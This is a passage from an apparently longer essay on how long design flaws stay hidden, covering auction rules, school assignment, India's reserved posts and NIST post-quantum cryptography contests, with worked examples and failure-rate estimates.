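Bond dealers and parents choosing schools are better placed to exploit a flaw than German parties were with negative voting weight. They face the same rules repeatedly, or know people who have faced them, and they can gain money or a school place by misstating what they would pay or which schools they prefer. Flaws in auctions and matching procedures should therefore become known sooner, and participants do sometimes notice them first, but people who profit from a flaw have little reason to publish it.

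### From one item to several

In a second-price auction of a single item, bidders do best to bid honestly, because the winner pays the second-highest bid rather than their own. The economist William Vickrey made this argument in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Stamp dealers had already used the format in the nineteenth century, as *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) describes. Vickrey also saw that a dishonest seller could slip in a late bid just below the top one to raise the price, and he suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the bids.

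A year earlier, Milton Friedman had proposed a similar-looking rule for selling US government debt. The Treasury made successful bidders pay whatever they had bid. In Friedman's uniform-price auction, dealers still state how much they want at each price and the Treasury still accepts the highest bids until it has sold everything, but all the winners pay the same market-clearing price. If each bidder wants only one unit and the price is the highest losing bid, the two rules match exactly, and Vickrey showed that honest bidding remains best. Honest bidding may no longer be best if any bidder wants more than one unit.

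Suppose a seller is auctioning two identical units. A dealer values each at 10, and a rival wants only one and values it at 8. The price is the highest losing bid.

| Dealer's bids | Rival's bid | Units the dealer wins | Price per unit | Dealer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 20 − 16 = 4 |
| 10 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| 10 only | 8 | 1 | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 |

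If the dealer bids honestly, they win both units at 8 each, the price set by the rival's losing bid. If they bid for only one unit, there is no losing bid, so both bidders get a unit for free. Economists call this demand reduction. The seller loses 16 in revenue, and the second unit goes to the rival, who values it at 8, instead of the dealer, who values it at 10. Lowering the second bid to 7 would leave the dealer worse off than bidding honestly, because that rejected bid would set the price of the first unit.

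Vickrey described the problem in the same 1961 article. He wrote that combining two single-unit buyers into one buyer who wants two units creates "a built-in collusion", and that this buyer's bid for the second unit will allow for its effect on the price of the first. The latency, measured from Friedman's proposal, is therefore about a year. A stricter standard would require a full equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no bidder gains by departing alone. *Bidding Behavior in Multi Unit Auctions* (2016) credits Robert Wilson (1979) and Back and Zender (1993) with first showing demand reduction in that form. Even using Wilson's date, the flaw was in print thirteen years before the Treasury tried the rule.

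Many people who argued about Treasury auctions seem to have overlooked that bidders who want several units can gain by understating what they would pay in a uniform-price auction. In 1991 a scandal over Salomon Brothers' bidding revived interest in Friedman's proposal for such an auction, and he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that bidders need only know the most they were willing to pay for different quantities. Merton Miller, also a Nobel laureate, told the *New York Times*, "You just bid what you think it's worth." The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission made a similar claim in a joint report in 1992. Ausubel and Cramton (1998), in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, called this the "uniform-price auction fallacy". They blamed a false analogy with the second-price auction, which was well known to encourage honest bids, because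 the uniform-price auction looked like the same design for several units.

The Treasury began a trial of uniform pricing in September 1992 and adopted it for all its marketable securities in November 1998. In the published version of their article, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) trace part of the Treasury's reasoning to a theorem about auctions of single items, under which second-price auctions raise more money than first-price ones.

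By 1998 economists had made a much stronger case against the analogy than Vickrey's paragraph. Several had analysed auctions of two units in 1995, and Ausubel and Cramton had circulated a proof that a uniform-price auction will, in almost all circumstances, sometimes fail to give units to the bidders who value them most. The simplest version, in which each bidder values every unit equally up to some maximum quantity, is a proof by contradiction. If the units always went to the bidders who valued them most, each bidder would have to offer the same price for every unit, and all bidders would have to use the same formula to choose it. A bidder's offer for her first few units never sets the price, so she should offer her true value for those, and therefore for all of them. But if everyone else bids honestly, she gains by lowering her offer for the later units, because that offer may set the price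 of the earlier ones.

Ausubel and colleagues cite experiments in which people reduced their demand as predicted, both in internet auctions with two bidders and two units and in laboratory auctions by Kagel and Levin. In sports card auctions with more than two bidders, the effect shrank as competition grew but did not disappear.

Vickrey also had a correct rule for several units, under which each winner pays an amount equal to the loss that her winning causes the other bidders. In the example, an honest dealer takes one unit that the rival values at 8, so the dealer pays 8 for the pair and gains 12. A dealer who bids for only one unit causes the others no loss, pays nothing and gains 10, so honest bidding is again best.

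### One bidder under two names

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 extended this payment rule to a much wider range of decisions, and economists now call the result the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. In a VCG auction of different items, people can bid for any combination, and the seller chooses the allocation with the highest total of accepted bids. Each winner pays the highest total the other bidders could have reached without her, minus the total of their accepted bids with her taking part. A bidder acting alone under her own name can never gain by misstating what the items are worth to her.

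Suppose one bidder offers 10 for a pair of items and nothing for either alone. A second bidder values each item at 4, so the pair at 8.

| How the second bidder bids | Wins | Pays | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 for each item, under one name | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 10 for each item, under one name | Both items | 10 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| 10 for one item under each of two names | Both items | 0 | 8 − 0 = 8 |

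In the second row, the bidder displaces the rival and pays the full amount of the rival's bid. In the third, the seller sees three bidders. Without the first name, the best available total would be 10, from either the rival or the second name. With the first name present, the second name's accepted bid is still 10. The first name pays the difference between these two amounts, which is zero, and the same calculation gives zero for the second name. The seller receives nothing for two items, although the rival had honestly offered 10 for them.

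*A Limitation of the Generalized Vickrey Auction in Electronic Commerce* (Sakurai, Yokoo and Matsubara, 1999) reported the flaw 26 years after Groves's article and 28 years after Clarke's. The old theorem is still correct. It shows that no participant on a given list gains by misreporting what they want, but it assumes that nobody bids under more than one name. That assumption was fairly safe in a saleroom, where the auctioneer can see who is bidding, and much less safe on the internet, where one person can have several email addresses. The attack was therefore harder to carry out for much of those 26 years. A bidder in 1973 could have sent a friend to place the extra bids, but by 1999 a bidder could place them alone.

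The trick can lose money. If the rival had offered 15, the two names would still have won with bids of 10 each, but each would have paid 5, a total of 10 for items worth 8. A cheat therefore needs some idea of what the rival will offer, or must be willing to bid very high.

No rule for auctioning combinations of items can both resist bids made under false names and always give the items to the people who value them most. In *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2000) proposed a rule that resists such bids but does not always allocate the items this way. In their simulations, it still did better than the crude remedy of selling everything as one bundle.

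### Boston's school places

Boston asked families to rank public schools. Each school began by considering only the children who had listed it first. If there were too many, it chose among them by priority, for example by whether a child had a sibling there. Those places were final. Schools with places left then considered the children who had listed them second, and so on. A child who missed her first choice could lose a place at her second to children who had lower priority there but had listed it first.

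In a hypothetical example, three children, Omar, Nina and Pia, are seeking places at three schools, and each school has one place. Omar has the highest priority at Hill, and Nina has higher priority than Pia at Lake.

| Child | True order of preference | Boston's rule, honest lists | Boston's rule, Nina lists Lake first | Deferred acceptance, honest lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nina | Hill, Lake, Mill | Mill | Lake | Lake |
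| Omar | Hill, Lake, Mill | Hill | Hill | Hill |
| Pia | Lake, Hill, Mill | Lake | Mill | Mill |

Nina misses out on Lake because she lists her schools honestly, even though she outranks Pia there. By the time Hill turns her down, Lake has given away its only place. If her parents see this coming, they put Lake first and she gets in.

The last column shows the remedy, deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Schools accept children only provisionally until no applications remain. Lake first holds Pia, then replaces her with Nina after Hill rejects Nina. Pia then applies to Hill, loses to Omar, and ends up at Mill. By the early 1980s, economists and mathematicians had proved that no child can gain from a false list, so a family risks nothing by listing its favourite school first.

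Deferred acceptance was already four decades old when Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez identified the flaw in Boston's school assignment rule in 2003. Kominers and Sönmez (2013), in *Designing for Diversity in Matching*, write that debates about school choice had paid little attention to the mechanics of assignment until then. The Boston School Committee voted to switch to deferred acceptance in July 2005. Chicago still adopted a version of Boston's old rule for its selective high schools in 2009, then abandoned it at once.

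Some parents seem to have worked out the tactics without the economists' article. The West Zone Parents Group, which had about 180 members, met regularly before admissions season to discuss tactics. Its minutes for 27 October 2003 recommend putting a school you like that is undersubscribed at the top of the list. The alternative was to gamble on a popular school and choose a second one that you had a real chance of getting. This is exactly what the article's analysis implies. The article dates from the same year, but it is hard to believe that the group got its advice from an economics journal.

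In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) examined the city's records of families' school lists and assignments. Some parents evidently paid attention to how many places each school had, and others did not. Many of the children left without a place could have had one at a school on their list if their parents had ranked the schools differently.

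It is uncertain how long the flaw went unpublished, because the rule was an administrative procedure and not a published theory. A lawsuit against the School Committee describes a child's applications in 1996, apparently under the same rule, which would mean that at least seven years passed before the flaw appeared in print.

### India's reserved posts

India reserves public jobs and university places in two ways, which the Supreme Court named vertical and horizontal reservations in 1992. Vertical reservations set positions aside for historically oppressed groups such as the Scheduled Castes. A Scheduled Caste candidate who scores well enough for an open position takes it and does not use up a reserved one. Horizontal reservations guarantee a minimum number of positions to groups such as women or people with disabilities, and they usually apply separately within the open positions and within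 each set of reserved ones.

The 1992 judgment did not explain how to apply both at once. The court did so in 1995 in *Anil Kumar Gupta v. State of U.P.* Officials were to fill the open posts and then the reserved posts, each by merit. If either list had too few women, officials were to replace the lowest-scoring men with the next highest-scoring women. In the open posts, however, the replacements could only be women from the general category, meaning those outside the protected groups.

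Sönmez and Yenmez (2021), in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?*, show the result with five candidates, two open posts and one post reserved for a protected group. One open post is guaranteed to a woman. (The marks below are invented, but the order is theirs.)

| Candidate | Marks | Under the 1995 rule | Under the corrected rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-category man | 90 | Open post | Open post |
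| General-category man | 85 | None | None |
| Scheduled Caste man | 80 | Reserved post | Reserved post |
| Scheduled Caste woman | 75 | None | Open post for a woman |
| General-category woman | 60 | Open post for a woman | None |

The Scheduled Caste woman goes without a job while a woman from a more privileged group gets one with lower marks. She could have had that job by not mentioning her caste, since candidates do not have to declare it, so a policy meant to help her penalised her for using it. Not declaring caste didn't always work, because officials can often infer it from a surname or a diploma. Sönmez and Yenmez document cases in which officials used such inferences to deny women open posts, apparently on instructions from local governing bodies in some places.

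Sönmez and Yenmez attribute thousands of lawsuits and interrupted recruitment across India to the defect. By June 2021, a search for "horizontal reservation" in a database of Indian law found 2,067 cases in the Supreme Court and the state High Courts, though some may not have involved this defect.

In March 2019 they circulated a first draft that proposed a remedy, letting every woman compete for the open posts guaranteed to women. The High Court of Gujarat arrived at the same rule in August 2020 and set out the steps for officials. If 17 of 51 open posts are for women and the merit list contains only 10 women, officials delete the last seven men and add the next seven women, and "category does not matter". In December 2020, in *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh*, three Supreme Court judges struck down the old procedure and endorsed Gujarat's.

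The judges also held that the old procedure had rested on a misreading of the 1995 judgment. If they were right, the flaw was in how people understood the rule, not in the rule itself. Even so, officials had applied that misreading to candidates for 25 years.

Sönmez and Yenmez then proved that when each candidate can claim at most one horizontal guarantee, Gujarat's procedure is the only one that meets all the requirements in the 2020 judgment. But a woman with a disability can claim two. Suppose there are two posts, one guaranteed to a woman and one to a person with a disability. The candidates, from best to worst, are a disabled woman, a non-disabled man and a non-disabled woman. If officials count the disabled woman towards the women's guarantee, nobody is left to fill the disability guarantee, and the man gets the second post. If they count her towards the disability guarantee, the non-disabled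 woman gets it. Indian law does not specify how to count her. Sönmez and Yenmez recommend counting each person once, in whatever way satisfies the most guarantees, while *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026) analyses a system that counts her towards both.

Old disputes took time to resolve. Nearly two years after the Supreme Court's new ruling, the Madhya Pradesh High Court (2022) applied it to decide a petition from 2017.

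### Who noticed, and who published

| Rule | Introduced | Flaw first in public | Latency | Who was using the rule meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform-price auction | 1960 | 1961 | About a year | The Treasury had not yet adopted it |
| VCG mechanism, false names | 1973 | 1999 | 26 years | Very few sellers of combinations |
| Boston's school assignment | By 1996, apparently | 2003 | At least 7 years | Thousands of families |
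| India's reserved posts | 1995 | Before 2019, in court | Under 24 years | Public employers across India |

The table gives little support to the idea that flaws surface sooner when more money is at stake. Trillions of dollars eventually passed through uniform-price auctions, and their flaw surfaced fastest, but a professor who wasn't buying bonds found it three decades before the Treasury's trial. The false-name flaw fits the idea better, because hardly any money could be made from it until people began selling things online. Even then, it was reported by researchers, not by a seller who had been cheated.

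Participants with a stake in the outcome do seem to learn of a flaw sooner. Boston parents worked out the right tactics for placing a child. Indian candidates learned that declaring their caste could keep them from getting a post. For bond dealers, the evidence is in their bids. *Bid Shading and Bidder Surplus in the U.S. Treasury Auction System*, by Hortaçsu, Kastl and Zhang, studies sales between July 2009 and October 2013 and estimates what bidders were willing to pay. The primary dealers, the large firms that also pass on other people's bids, valued the securities more highly than anyone else did. They still offered lower prices because they were better able to bid below their true values, and they could do this without publishing what they knew.

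Whether such knowledge becomes public seems to depend on who is losing. A family that gains by ordering its list strategically has a reason to tell its friends but not the whole city, because the tactic works less well once everybody uses it. The family that loses may never learn that another order would have worked. A taxpayer who loses a fraction of a cent to a bond dealer doesn't notice. But an Indian candidate who finds that a woman with lower marks has been hired knows what has happened to her and can go to court, where each judgment leaves a dated public record. The flaw in India therefore stayed hidden for less than the 24 years between the 1995 ruling and the economists' draft, because High Court judgments had already described the failing case. The Supreme Court relied on several of those judgments in 2020.

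Complaints were slow to change the rule, however. Thousands of cases went through the courts before the highest court addressed the defect directly, possibly because each looked like a dispute over one recruitment. Economists contributed a short general example and a replacement rule, neither of which the litigants had offered. Flaws can also be found without any complaints. Other economists found the missing condition in Hatfield and Milgrom's matching theorem by reading it, and no hospital ever complained about it.

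### Living with an exploitable rule

The damage from such rules can be small relative to the amount sold. Hortaçsu and colleagues put bidders' total profit in Treasury auctions at about 3 basis points, or three cents per hundred dollars of debt, and the loss from securities not going to the bidders who valued them most at about 2 basis points. The US borrows so much that even these percentages amount to large sums. Somaini (2014), in a discussion under the same title, puts the primary dealers' share of the profit at $6.3 billion on $27 trillion of securities. But he points out that bidders' profit is an upper limit on what taxpayers could save, since no seller can expect to leave buyers with no profit.

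The alternatives are not clearly better. Bidders who pay what they bid also bid less than their true values, and Ausubel and Cramton show that either format can raise more money, depending on what the bidders want. A study of Turkish auctions found that paying your bid had raised more than uniform pricing would have, but the difference was too small to show which would raise more in future. Under Vickrey's rule, bidders do best by bidding their true values, but large buyers pay less per unit than small ones, an objection Vickrey raised himself. Friedman's reform may therefore have been a reasonable choice, even though his argument for it was mistaken. This defence of uniform pricing is weaker where a few firms dominate a market. Britain introduced uniform pricing for wholesale electricity in 1990 and dropped it in 2000.

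Boston's rule also has an advantage, because it can give a place to the child whose family wants it more. Suppose Nina's parents slightly prefer Hill to Lake, Omar's think Hill is far better, and a lottery decides who has priority at Hill. Under Boston's rule, Nina's parents will probably play safe and list Lake first, which leaves Hill to Omar. Deferred acceptance cannot do this, because it uses only the order of the schools on each list, and the two lists are identical.

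That argument holds only if families know how many places each school has and roughly how others will apply. Treasury dealers bid against one another for a living and can be expected to know when to hold back. In Boston, though, parents who listed the schools they wanted were competing with a group that met every year to discuss what to list instead. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues therefore defended the 2005 change on grounds of equal access, because under deferred acceptance a family that has never heard of the tactics does as well as one that has.

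## How fast flaws surface when every proposal is tracked

Most of the cases so far are famous, so they are poor evidence of what share of proposals fail, or how soon. A public contest gives better evidence, because all its entries are on record before anyone knows which will fail.

In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a contest for encryption and signature schemes that a quantum computer could not break. (A signature scheme lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key.) Teams submitted 82 schemes, according to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's essay *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Competition* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2022). NIST posted the 69 complete ones at the end of 2017.

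In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) determined what had happened to all 69 proposals by 1 November 2023. He helped break four of them and is a sharp critic of NIST, so he is not a neutral observer. He chose this contest partly because it was prominent. A researcher who can study any set of designs may unintentionally pick one that gives an interesting result.

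### What counted as broken

AES-128 is a standard cipher with a 128-bit key, so an attacker has 2¹²⁸ possible keys to search. NIST required that breaking any submission take at least as much computation as that search. Bernstein calls a submission broken if, with its smallest proposed parameters, such as key sizes, a public attack on the property it claimed takes less computation than an AES-128 key search. He looks only at the original 2017 versions and ignores software errors. If it is unclear how much computation an attack takes, he counts the submission as unbroken.

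| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken at the end of round one | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Of those 48, chosen by NIST for round two | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Of those 48, rejected by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

These totals don't depend much on the threshold Bernstein used. If it had been a billion times lower, only one of the 33 schemes would have met it: EMBLEM, which he estimates is about 128 times easier to break than the rules allowed. He considers 20 of the 33 to take practically no effort to break, in most cases because somebody had carried out the attack. One team recovered the secret in a scheme called Edon-K in less than a minute, and an attack on another, CFPKM, ran faster than the scheme's own software.

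Schneier wrote in 2022 that attacks had removed 25 schemes in the first round and eight in the second, while Bernstein counts 21 in the first.

Bernstein compared his results with the optimistic guess that at least 90% of the schemes in each group would be secure. If each of NIST's 28 choices independently had a one-in-ten chance of failing, ten or more would fail in about one contest in 4,000.

### The falling hazard rate

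NIST announced the round-two candidates on 30 January 2019, about 13 months after posting the submissions. By then researchers had broken 21 of the 69. If every unbroken scheme has the same chance h of being broken each month (the hazard rate), the share still unbroken after 13 months is (1 − h)¹³. Setting this equal to 48/69 gives a hazard rate of about 2.8% a month. Over the next 57 months, researchers broke 12 of the remaining 48. Setting (1 − h)⁵⁷ equal to 36/48 gives about 0.5% a month, less than a fifth of the earlier rate.

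No constant rate fits both periods. A rate of about 0.9% a month would break 33 schemes in 70 months, but only about eight of them in the first 13 months.

The high early rate closely matches an earlier estimate. Bernstein had used the 15 entrants to the contest that produced AES in the late 1990s to estimate that a new cipher has about a one in three chance of being publicly broken within a year, or 3.3% a month. The match may be partly luck, because his estimate rests on only about five broken ciphers, which were of a very different type from the 2017 submissions.

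The hazard rate can fall over time even if no proposal becomes any safer. Suppose 30 of 100 proposals are flimsy, with a 15% chance of being broken each month, and 70 are sturdy, with a 0.4% chance. The group's hazard rate starts at 4.8% a month. After two years almost all the flimsy proposals have been broken and the rate is about 0.5%, although each survivor is as breakable as it was on the first day. Attackers may also have worked hardest in the first year, when they had 69 new targets, and the totals can't separate these two explanations.

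The later rate also averages over years with very different numbers of breaks. The papers Bernstein cites for ten of the twelve later breaks date from 2020, and those for the other two from 2022. Some papers broke several designs at once. One by Bardet and seven colleagues broke LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC, which all relied on the same kind of error-correcting code. Another broke LEDAkem and LEDApkc, and a third broke BIG QUAKE and Round2. The twelve breaks therefore came from seven discoveries, which makes the 0.5% much less certain than it would be with twelve independent breaks.

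The 36 schemes without a known break may still be breakable. Kyber won the contest for encryption and is now the standard called ML-KEM. Its designers estimated that the best attack on its smallest version would take 2¹⁵¹ elementary computing steps, but gave a range from 2¹³⁵ to 2¹⁶⁵. NIST's estimate for breaking AES-128 is 2¹⁴³, which lies inside that range, so Kyber counts as unbroken under Bernstein's rule. Twelve of the 28 schemes that NIST chose rely on lattices, as Kyber does, and one advance could weaken several of them at once. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, wrote in its 2026 article *ML-DSA will have to do* that the lattice schemes now in use have parameters well above the 128-bit level to allow for such an advance.

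### Rainbow and SIKE

The two breaks of 2022 were the most embarrassing, because both schemes had lasted into the contest's final stages.

Rainbow is a signature scheme that Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed in 2005. Its public key is a list of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a signature is a set of values for the unknowns that makes the equations produce numbers computed from the message. Finding a signature is hard for everyone except the signer, who knows a hidden set of vectors on which the equations become simple. An older scheme, unbalanced oil and vinegar (UOV), works the same way but needs very large public keys. Rainbow shrank the keys by arranging hidden sets in layers.

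In February 2022, 17 years after Rainbow's publication, Ward Beullens published an attack that uses its layers. The attacker picks a vector at random. About one time in sixteen, the vector has a special relation to the innermost hidden set that lets the attacker write simple linear equations for one of the hidden vectors. These equations eliminate about two thirds of the unknowns and leave a system small enough to solve. Beullens recovered a secret key in 53 hours on average on an ordinary laptop. At the time, Rainbow was a finalist and NIST was about to make its decision.

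SIKE is an encryption scheme built on SIDH, a 2011 method for agreeing on a key. SIDH uses isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Each applies a secret isogeny and publishes the resulting curve. Each also publishes where the secret isogeny sends certain points on the starting curve, which the other needs to compute the shared key.

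In the summer of 2022, Castryck and Decru, and independently Maino and Martindale, showed how to compute the secret isogeny from those extra points. Their main tool was a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before the scheme was designed. Castryck and Decru broke a version of SIKE in about ten minutes on a single processor core, and a later improvement broke the largest version in 11 seconds. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024) write in their report for NIST, *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, that attempts to patch the scheme failed.

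| Scheme | Design published | Submitted to NIST | Broken | Latency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rainbow | 2005 | 2017 | 2022 | 17 years |
| SIKE | 2011, as SIDH | 2017 | 2022 | 11 years |

Counting from the start of the contest in 2017, both schemes would have lasted less than five years. Hazard rates measured from that date leave out the earlier years that some designs had already survived.

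People disagree about whether these two cases count against NIST. Schneier called Rainbow a close call but thought it showed that the process was working, because the attack came before NIST had set a standard. Cloudflare makes a similar argument about SIKE, since experts already had doubts about the extra points and NIST put the scheme through another round instead of standardising it. But Bernstein points out that NIST chose SIKE for that round only a few weeks before an attack broke it. The doubts delayed SIKE, but nobody had turned them into an attack in eleven years.

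### Why NIST's choices did worse

When NIST's experts chose 28 of the 48 unbroken submissions, they had a year of published attacks to learn from. Even so, 36% of the schemes they chose later failed, compared with 10% of those they rejected.

Bernstein calculated how likely a result this bad would be if NIST had picked its 28 submissions at random and each submission failed independently with the same probability. The chance of at least ten failures among the 28, with at most twelve among all 48, would be below 1% whatever that probability was. This figure overstates the evidence because it also includes the chance of having so few failures overall. Given twelve failures, a random choice of 28 would include ten or more of them about 4% of the time.

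The failures were not independent either, as Bernstein acknowledges. If the four schemes that Bardet and colleagues broke count as one design, and LEDAkem and LEDApkc as another, the chosen group has 6 failures in 24 and the rejected group 2 in 20. If the failures were distributed at random, at least 6 of the 8 would land in the chosen group nearly one time in five. NIST's choices may have been no worse than random, though it is still striking that they were not clearly better.

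One of Bernstein's two main explanations for the gap, if it is real, is that NIST cared more about speed than security, and that faster schemes tend to be weaker. NIST described three of the 20 rejected schemes as too inefficient and did not explain how it chose the other 17. However, Bernstein did not measure whether the faster submissions failed more often. SIKE also fits this explanation badly, since it was slow and attracted interest for its small keys. NIST's stated priorities are the opposite of what Bernstein suggests, as Alagic and colleagues list security as the most important factor, ahead of cost and performance.

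The other explanation is that attackers may prefer to work on schemes that could become standards, so flaws in the rejected ones stay hidden. Bernstein's example is an attack on a family of signature schemes that includes GeMSS, which NIST chose, and Gui and DualModeMS, which it rejected. The paper describing the attack gives detailed estimates of the computation required only for GeMSS. But the attack also applies to the rejected schemes, and several other rejected schemes are closely related to ones NIST kept, so rejection didn't always keep attackers away.

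Later work supports the attention hypothesis. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the source code and documents of old contest entries, including many that few people had studied since their rejection. The models had to write attacks that a program could test against fresh secrets. They found attacks on two schemes that NIST had rejected and Bernstein had listed as unbroken. One model's attack on KINDI exposed an error in the scheme's published security proof, and models broke LIMA by exploiting a weakness that its vague specification had left in the software.

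The gap narrows if newer findings count. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) lists GeMSS as broken, although Bernstein had found the cost of the attack too uncertain to say so. By his figures, the same attack is cheaper against Gui and DualModeMS, so anyone who counts GeMSS should count them as well. Adding these three schemes, KINDI and LIMA puts the chosen group at 11 of 28 and the rejected group at 6 of 20, or 39% against 30%. (A strict reader would leave LIMA out, because the weakness was in the software.)

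The rules of a contest can also influence which attacks people look for. None of the 33 breaks needed a quantum computer, even though the contest was about quantum attacks. A submission counted as broken if an attack needed fewer than 2¹²⁸ ordinary operations or fewer than about 2⁶⁴ quantum ones. For almost all submissions, the best known attacks were closer to the ordinary target, so attackers had little reason to work on quantum methods. Bernstein thinks this may have delayed the discovery of quantum attacks, though there may also be few to find.

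### The signature schemes of 2023

NIST invited more signature schemes in 2022 because most of those it had chosen relied on lattices. It received 50 by June 2023 and posted 40 of them on 17 July. According to NIST's *History of PQC Digital Signature Schemes Round 1 Updates* (2024), eight had drawn public comments by the next day and 16 by 3 August. Some comments described complete breaks, though not all were attacks. The designer of one scheme, 3WISE, agreed that it was insecure and left it in the contest so that others could learn from it.

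By October 2024, when the first round ended, researchers had reported attacks on the designs of at least 15 of the 40:

- NIST dropped 13 of these: 3WISE, AIMer, Biscuit, DME-Sign, EagleSign, EHT, eMLE-Sig 2.0, Enhanced pqsigRM, FuLeeca, HPPC, KAZ-SIGN, VOX and Xifrat1-Sign.I.
- It kept SDitH and SNOVA.

This count is looser than Bernstein's because it includes attacks that only slightly reduced a scheme's security. For example, SDitH's designers had overestimated its strength by a few bits and adjusted the parameters. Two of the dropped schemes, DME-Sign and Enhanced pqsigRM, were new versions of submissions that had failed in the first round of the earlier contest.

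Some of these cases fit the idea that better performance comes with weaker security. EagleSign's designers claimed that it was simpler and performed better than the two lattice signatures NIST had already chosen. Pulles and Tibouchi showed that its signatures leak information about the private key, and that a few hundred signatures are enough to recover all of it. SNOVA adds structure to UOV to make the public keys much smaller. Researchers found two attacks on it in the first round. NIST questioned its security but kept it, because the versions that survived had the smallest public keys of any UOV-based scheme. Cloudflare reports that attackers have exploited SNOVA's added structure several times, and that its designers have responded each time with a new version that performs even better. MAYO also adds structure to UOV, but more cautiously, and nobody has yet found an attack on that structure.

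NIST's rules encouraged such risks by requiring any new scheme not based on lattices to offer at least one large performance advantage over SPHINCS+, the slow but conservative signature scheme NIST had already selected.

In May 2026, Moody, Alagic and colleagues (2026) announced in *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* that NIST was keeping nine schemes for a third round. By then new attacks had forced the designers of UOV and MAYO to change their original parameters. Adding those two and HAWK, which left the contest after an attack in 2026, brings the count to 18 of 40.

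| Contest and period | Broken or weakened | Hazard rate per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AES ciphers, first 12 months | About 5 of 15 | 3.3% |
| 2017 submissions, first 13 months | 21 of 69 | 2.8% |
| 2017 submissions, next 57 months | 12 of 48 | 0.5% |
| 2023 signatures, first 15 months | 15 of 40 | 3.1% |
| 2023 signatures, next 25 months | 3 of 25 | 0.5% |

The early rates are similar in all three contests. If the 2023 count includes only the 13 schemes that NIST dropped, its early rate is 2.6%, still close to the others. The agreement between the two later rates means less, because the 2023 figure is based on three schemes, two of them from the same family.

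## What predicts how long a flaw stays hidden

The NIST contests provide a failure rate for a whole group of proposals, but not the reason one flaw is found within a year and another stays hidden for a century. The table lists nineteen flaws from the earlier sections, shortest latency first.

| Proposal and flaw | Published | Shown | Latency in years | What hid the flaw | Who found it, and how |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
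| Recursive authentication, reused pad | 1997 | 1997 | Under 1 | The proof put ideal encryption in place of exclusive-or | Ryan and Schneider, by attacking the part the proof left out |
| Uniform-price auction, demand reduction | 1960 | 1961 | About 1 | The rule resembled a sound one for single items | Vickrey, by economic theory |
| Zcash's SNARK, dependent polynomials | 2014 | 2015 | About 1 | An unproved lemma was false | Parno, who had helped design the original protocol |
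| Needham–Schroeder shared-key protocol, replay | 1978 | 1981 | 3 | The designers assumed that old keys stayed secret | Denning and Sacco, by asking what a leaked key allows |
| Zcash's SNARK, redundant elements | 2014 | 2019 | 4 to 5 | The modified protocol had no full proof | Gabizon, an insider, while preparing a talk |
| Matching with contracts, missing condition | 2005 | 2012 | 7 | The authors used an assumption without stating it | Aygun and Sönmez, by re-examining the theory |
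| Boston's school places, tactical lists | By 1996 | 2003 | At least 7 | Losing families could not see why they had lost | Parents by experience, and economists in print |
| Bank cards, tapped reader | Early 1980s | 1993 | About 10 | Card readers moved into shops | A thief at a filling station |
| SIKE, secret recovered from extra points | 2011 | 2022 | 11 | Nobody had connected the design with a 1997 theorem | Two teams of researchers, independently |
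| Wi-Fi handshake, key reinstallation | 2004 | 2017 | 13 | Separate proofs covered two parts that interact | Vanhoef and Piessens, by replaying a handshake message |
| OCB2, forgery | 2004 | 2018 | 14 | The proof used a theorem outside its conditions | Inoue and Minematsu, by mathematical analysis |
| Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, impersonation | 1978 | 1995 | 17 | The designers assumed honest users, and the attack needs two runs | Lowe, by analysing the protocol |
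| Rainbow, key recovery | 2005 | 2022 | 17 | The weakness lay deep in the mathematics of its layers | Beullens, by mathematical analysis |
| India's reserved posts | 1995 | Before 2019 | Under 24 | Each case may have looked like a local dispute | Candidates, in court |
| VCG auction, false names | 1973 | 1999 | 26 | The theorem took the list of bidders as given | Sakurai, Yokoo and Matsubara, by economic theory |
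| German electoral law, negative voting weight | 1956 | 1994 | 38 | Official results looked normal | Meyer, a lawyer, by recalculating with fewer votes |
| Largest-remainder method, Alabama paradox | 1792 | About 1880 | Almost 90 | A calculation for one size of parliament looks normal | Seaton, a census official, by comparing 76 sizes |
| Instant-runoff voting, non-monotonicity | About 1870 | 1973 to 1977 | Just over 100 | The vote counts must fall within narrow limits | Voting theorists, by proof and example |
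| Instant-runoff voting, no-show paradox | About 1870 | 1983 | Just over 110 | The vote counts must fall within narrow limits | Fishburn and Brams, by voting theory |

Most of these cases are well known, and famous cases over-represent long delays. Their causes also overlap, and six yes-or-no explanations can combine in 64 ways, so nineteen cases are too few to separate them. The field a rule belongs to is a much cruder guide, but it predicts the delay about as well as any of the six. The four longest delays were all in voting rules, and no other flaw stayed hidden for more than 26 years. But voting rules are also the oldest designs in the table, and for most of their history nobody had a computer to test them with.

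### Six candidate predictors

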